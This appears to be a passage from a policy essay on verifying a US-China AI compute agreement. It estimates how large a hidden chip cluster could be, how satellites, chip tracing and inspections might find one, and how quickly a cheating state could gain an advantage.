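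Whether a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban outright any single training run above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden facility would take to reach each limit if every H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
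|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

Under the strictest limit, a state could break the agreement in a month with 1,000 chips, and satellites would probably miss a project that small. Under the loosest limit, it would take eight years even with 10,000 chips, so a state that wanted to move faster would have to build a facility that is much easier to see.

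Two of the proposals would also ban any cluster above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ operations a second in one and 10²⁰ in the other. An H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the bans would start at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, sizes at which satellites are useful. Satellites could not enforce the same proposals' licensing rules, which would start at about 100 and 1,000 H100s, or a third proposal's plan to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

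The thresholds will also go out of date as chips improve. Ten megawatts of computing equipment provides about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the ratio for Huawei's Horinger campus, but about 23,000 at the ratio projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information. With more effort, analysts might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as little studied and very uncertain. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, the legal obstacles to inspection, and how two rival powers would check each other's enforcement. The upper figure of 100,000 is the weaker of the two because no test of disguised sites supports it.

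### A million chips unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten count chips instead of looking for buildings, starting from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

| Chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, with no company identified | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, including small companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million | 17% |

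They expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100s is a generous upper bound for a single site. They would use 1,000 to 1,500 MW, more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 uses, and a state could hardly disguise that much heat in one place. The missing chips are also likely to be scattered among thousands of small buyers, many of whom have no interest in hiding anything. The power supply would probably limit the size of a hidden facility long before the number of missing chips did.

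For a whole country, however, the bound may be too low, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. When Koopmanschap and Barten made their comparison, investigators had traced 78% of chips to an owner, but Epoch AI had mapped the sites of only 15%. A company working with its government could report thousands of chips as broken, lost or sold for scrap and send them to a hidden facility. The bound would miss these chips because they are among the 15.7 million with a known owner. An agreement would therefore need inspectors to physically count chips, starting with the largest owners.

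Smuggling makes the records even less reliable. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The report also examines who owns a "$4.6B chip importer" that American officials were already scrutinising. If $4.6 billion is the value of its imports, and each chip costs about $40,000 including its share of the server, that would buy about 115,000 chips. Some of the money may have been spent on unrestricted hardware, but a single importer of this size could supply the whole 100,000-chip project used as an example in earlier sections.

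Kondi's research also gives some reason for optimism, because an outsider could find records of the smuggling. But the buyers were evading American export controls, and many had no reason to keep their purchases out of their own government's databases. A state preparing to cheat on an agreement would hide its purchases more carefully.

Stopping new chips from reaching hidden facilities should be easier than finding old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

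### The hidden project in Plan A

The most detailed public estimate of how many chips a state could set aside before such controls began is part of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, describes year by year how the agreement would unfold. The group recommends Plan A's policies without predicting that governments will adopt them, but it does intend its account of the policies' effects as a prediction.

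In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that the other side can audit. AI development continues at a limited pace, pauses in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resumes in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how inspectors would search for existing chips. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Plan A estimates that the search would locate 98.5% of chips. The blog's author contributed some of the plan's text, so his summary is sympathetic.

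The group's analysis of hidden projects estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began preparing a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that both countries are competent and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the percentages convert as follows.

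| Estimate | Share of the world's AI computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden project in the scenario's story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate in mid-2026 | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Everything not located, if 1.5% refers to the world | 1.5% | 3 million |

The last row is six times the size of the project in the story. Part of the difference may be because Astral Codex Ten applies the 1.5% to each country's own stock of chips. If China had about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2029, a sixth of the world's total, 1.5% of them would be 500,000.

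The median covers chips diverted before the deal begins and does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later. The group thinks a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found, but is less sure of this than of the first stage. In the scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no such project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and better ways to audit AI systems. Neither is available today on the necessary scale, so this part of the argument is speculative.

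The group's assumption of one year's preparation also favours the searchers, because a state could prepare for longer. India dug its deepest nuclear test shafts 16 years before it used them. A state that expected an agreement could start buying chips through front companies several years early, though those chips would be far less powerful than the ones on sale in 2029.

The group's figures are for computing power and do not show whether a state could power and cool the chips unnoticed. At the ratio of power to computing projected for Omaha, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 220 MW before cooling, and at Horinger's ratio they would need about 1,050 MW. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 100 MW or so at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider concealment difficult. Split among twenty sites, it would come to 11 MW each, just large enough for Clymer's classifier to have a good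 chance of finding them if they looked like ordinary data centres. To hide the chips, a state would need a large smelter, a mine like Lefdal or several dozen smaller buildings, so running half a million chips in secret may be harder than diverting them.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the strategy as a whole. The team also disagreed about hidden projects while writing the scenario, and thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably. The range reflects this uncertainty, with a high end 14 times its low end.

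### Why a hidden project might take a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. One critic of the scenario was baffled that a hidden project would take so long, because in the same scenario without the deal, companies reach superintelligence about a year after the deal would have taken effect.

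The group replies that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the hidden project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research, which is about 200 times the computing power of a hidden project with 500,000.

A simple rule gives a rough check on this reply, though it is not the group's own model. Suppose that quadrupling the computing used for research doubles the speed of progress. A project with one two-hundredth of the computing then works at 1/√200, or about a fourteenth, of the normal speed, and needs 14 years to do one year's work. This agrees with the group's conclusion. But the answer is sensitive to both the size of the project and the rule:

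| Hidden H100-equivalents | If quadrupling computing doubles speed | If it takes 16 times as much computing to double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 million | 8.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 million | 5.8 years | 2.4 years |

So the claim that a hidden project would need over a decade is plausible for 500,000 H100-equivalents but doubtful for 3 million. Nobody knows which column is more accurate, especially once AI systems do most of the research.

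The calculation also assumes that the hidden project learns nothing from anyone else. Plan A would make AI research public, so a hidden project could read about every improvement in training methods. To limit this, the plan would have the declared companies make progress mainly by using more chips rather than by finding better methods, which a hidden project could copy. An agreement that kept research secret would leak less, but it would also make it harder for inspectors to see what the declared companies were doing.

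### Falling needs and failing chips

Better methods also let the same chips do more each year. Astral Codex Ten warns that university-scale hardware may one day be enough to train an AI system that now needs a data centre the size of a city. At that point no agreement could exclude cheating, because anyone might have a few scattered supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the main reason the search for hidden facilities is likely to fail first. The limits would have to fall as methods improved, until they reached sizes that satellites cannot detect.

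Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a site of 10,000 H100s could do what took 320,000 at the start. A government willing to ignore such a site in the first year might find it intolerable by the sixth. Restrictions on research could slow the decline, but according to Astral Codex Ten, stopping it completely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

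Chips also wear out. One critic of Plan A expects most of them to fail after about five years of use, a serious problem for a project that could not replace them. If half of the 500,000 failed every five years, 250,000 would remain after five years and 125,000 after ten. The operators could keep spares switched off, but would then start with fewer chips running. In the example above, improving methods would outweigh the failures. After five years the project would have half as many chips, but each could do as much as 32 did at the start, so the project would be 16 times as capable.

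A project that is 16 times as capable may still be further behind its rivals, because the declared data centres would benefit from the same methods and keep adding chips. Critics disagree about how much a hidden project's share of the world's computing matters. It is irrelevant if the fear is that the project will build a dangerous system at all, but it matters a great deal if the fear is that the project will give one country power over the other. For that reason, one member of the group thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a plan that dismantled the chip industry.

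A critic replies that a hidden project could be more dangerous in a world full of robots and large data centres, because a country that secretly built the best AI system could quickly put it to work on that equipment. Without a chip industry, the same system would have to build factories and weapons almost from nothing, and satellites would detect the construction. The critic's argument seems the stronger of the two if the hidden system is far ahead of everyone else's. If it is only slightly ahead, rival countries' declared systems could probably compete with it.

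### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the danger grows when computing continues to expand during a pause in AI development. Two countries have both stopped advancing their best AI systems, and one is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work, the leader would have a limited time to find out and respond before losing its lead. Gan calls this the response window.

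At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, not six, because the country behind normally gets most of its progress by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, such learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first, and the benefit fades as the gap closes. The window shrinks to 5.74 months after two years because both countries keep building data centres during the pause to serve their customers. The model assumes that computing doubles every six months and that, as in the simple rule above, quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A country that broke the agreement later would therefore catch up faster from the same gap in ability.

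A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, since inspectors have to discover cheating sooner to deter it. Eventually monitoring costs more than each country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement's life to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both sides also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, whereas Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

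Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12 months needed to catch up come from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not independent evidence for Plan A's timetable. The value each country places on winning is also an assumption. But whatever the exact figures, the time left to respond will shrink if the computing available to a cheat keeps growing and the gap stays the same.

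This does not apply directly to a fixed stock of hidden chips, because the growth in Gan's model comes from computing that a country continues to install. A fixed stock would not shrink the window in this way, though improving methods still could. The two dangers could combine if a hidden project did the forbidden research and the state then seized its declared data centres to run the result. The hidden project might stay small while the computing available to seize doubled every six months. Limiting the growth of declared data centres would slow this, but would also remove one of Plan A's main economic attractions.

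### Whether anyone would act

All these estimates are about finding a hidden project, but discovery deters cheating only if the other side is prepared to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not considered what should follow detection. The AI Futures Project describes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which depends on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres. That threat works well against declared sites because their locations are known. A government could also destroy declared sites in retaliation for a hidden facility it had not located, but it would need to be very sure that the facility existed.

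One critic of Plan A is less worried about hidden projects, arguing that two powers that feared AI enough to sign such a deal might not want to cheat. The critic also puts the chance that spies would expose a hidden project above 70%, and thinks bombing would probably follow. The counterargument is that both countries would still be tempted to cheat, because each would gain power from an AI system slightly better than the agreement allowed, while the risk of an accident would be shared. If they feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it.

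The standard of proof may matter more than either argument. Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% is for chips that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The United States might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments or a smelter that uses too much power, and would have to decide whether to act on it. In the nuclear cases, American officials needed about three years to become confident about Fordow after first noticing it, and about two to identify the reactor at Al Kibar after reports of a project in the area. Either delay would be too long for a 12-month response window.
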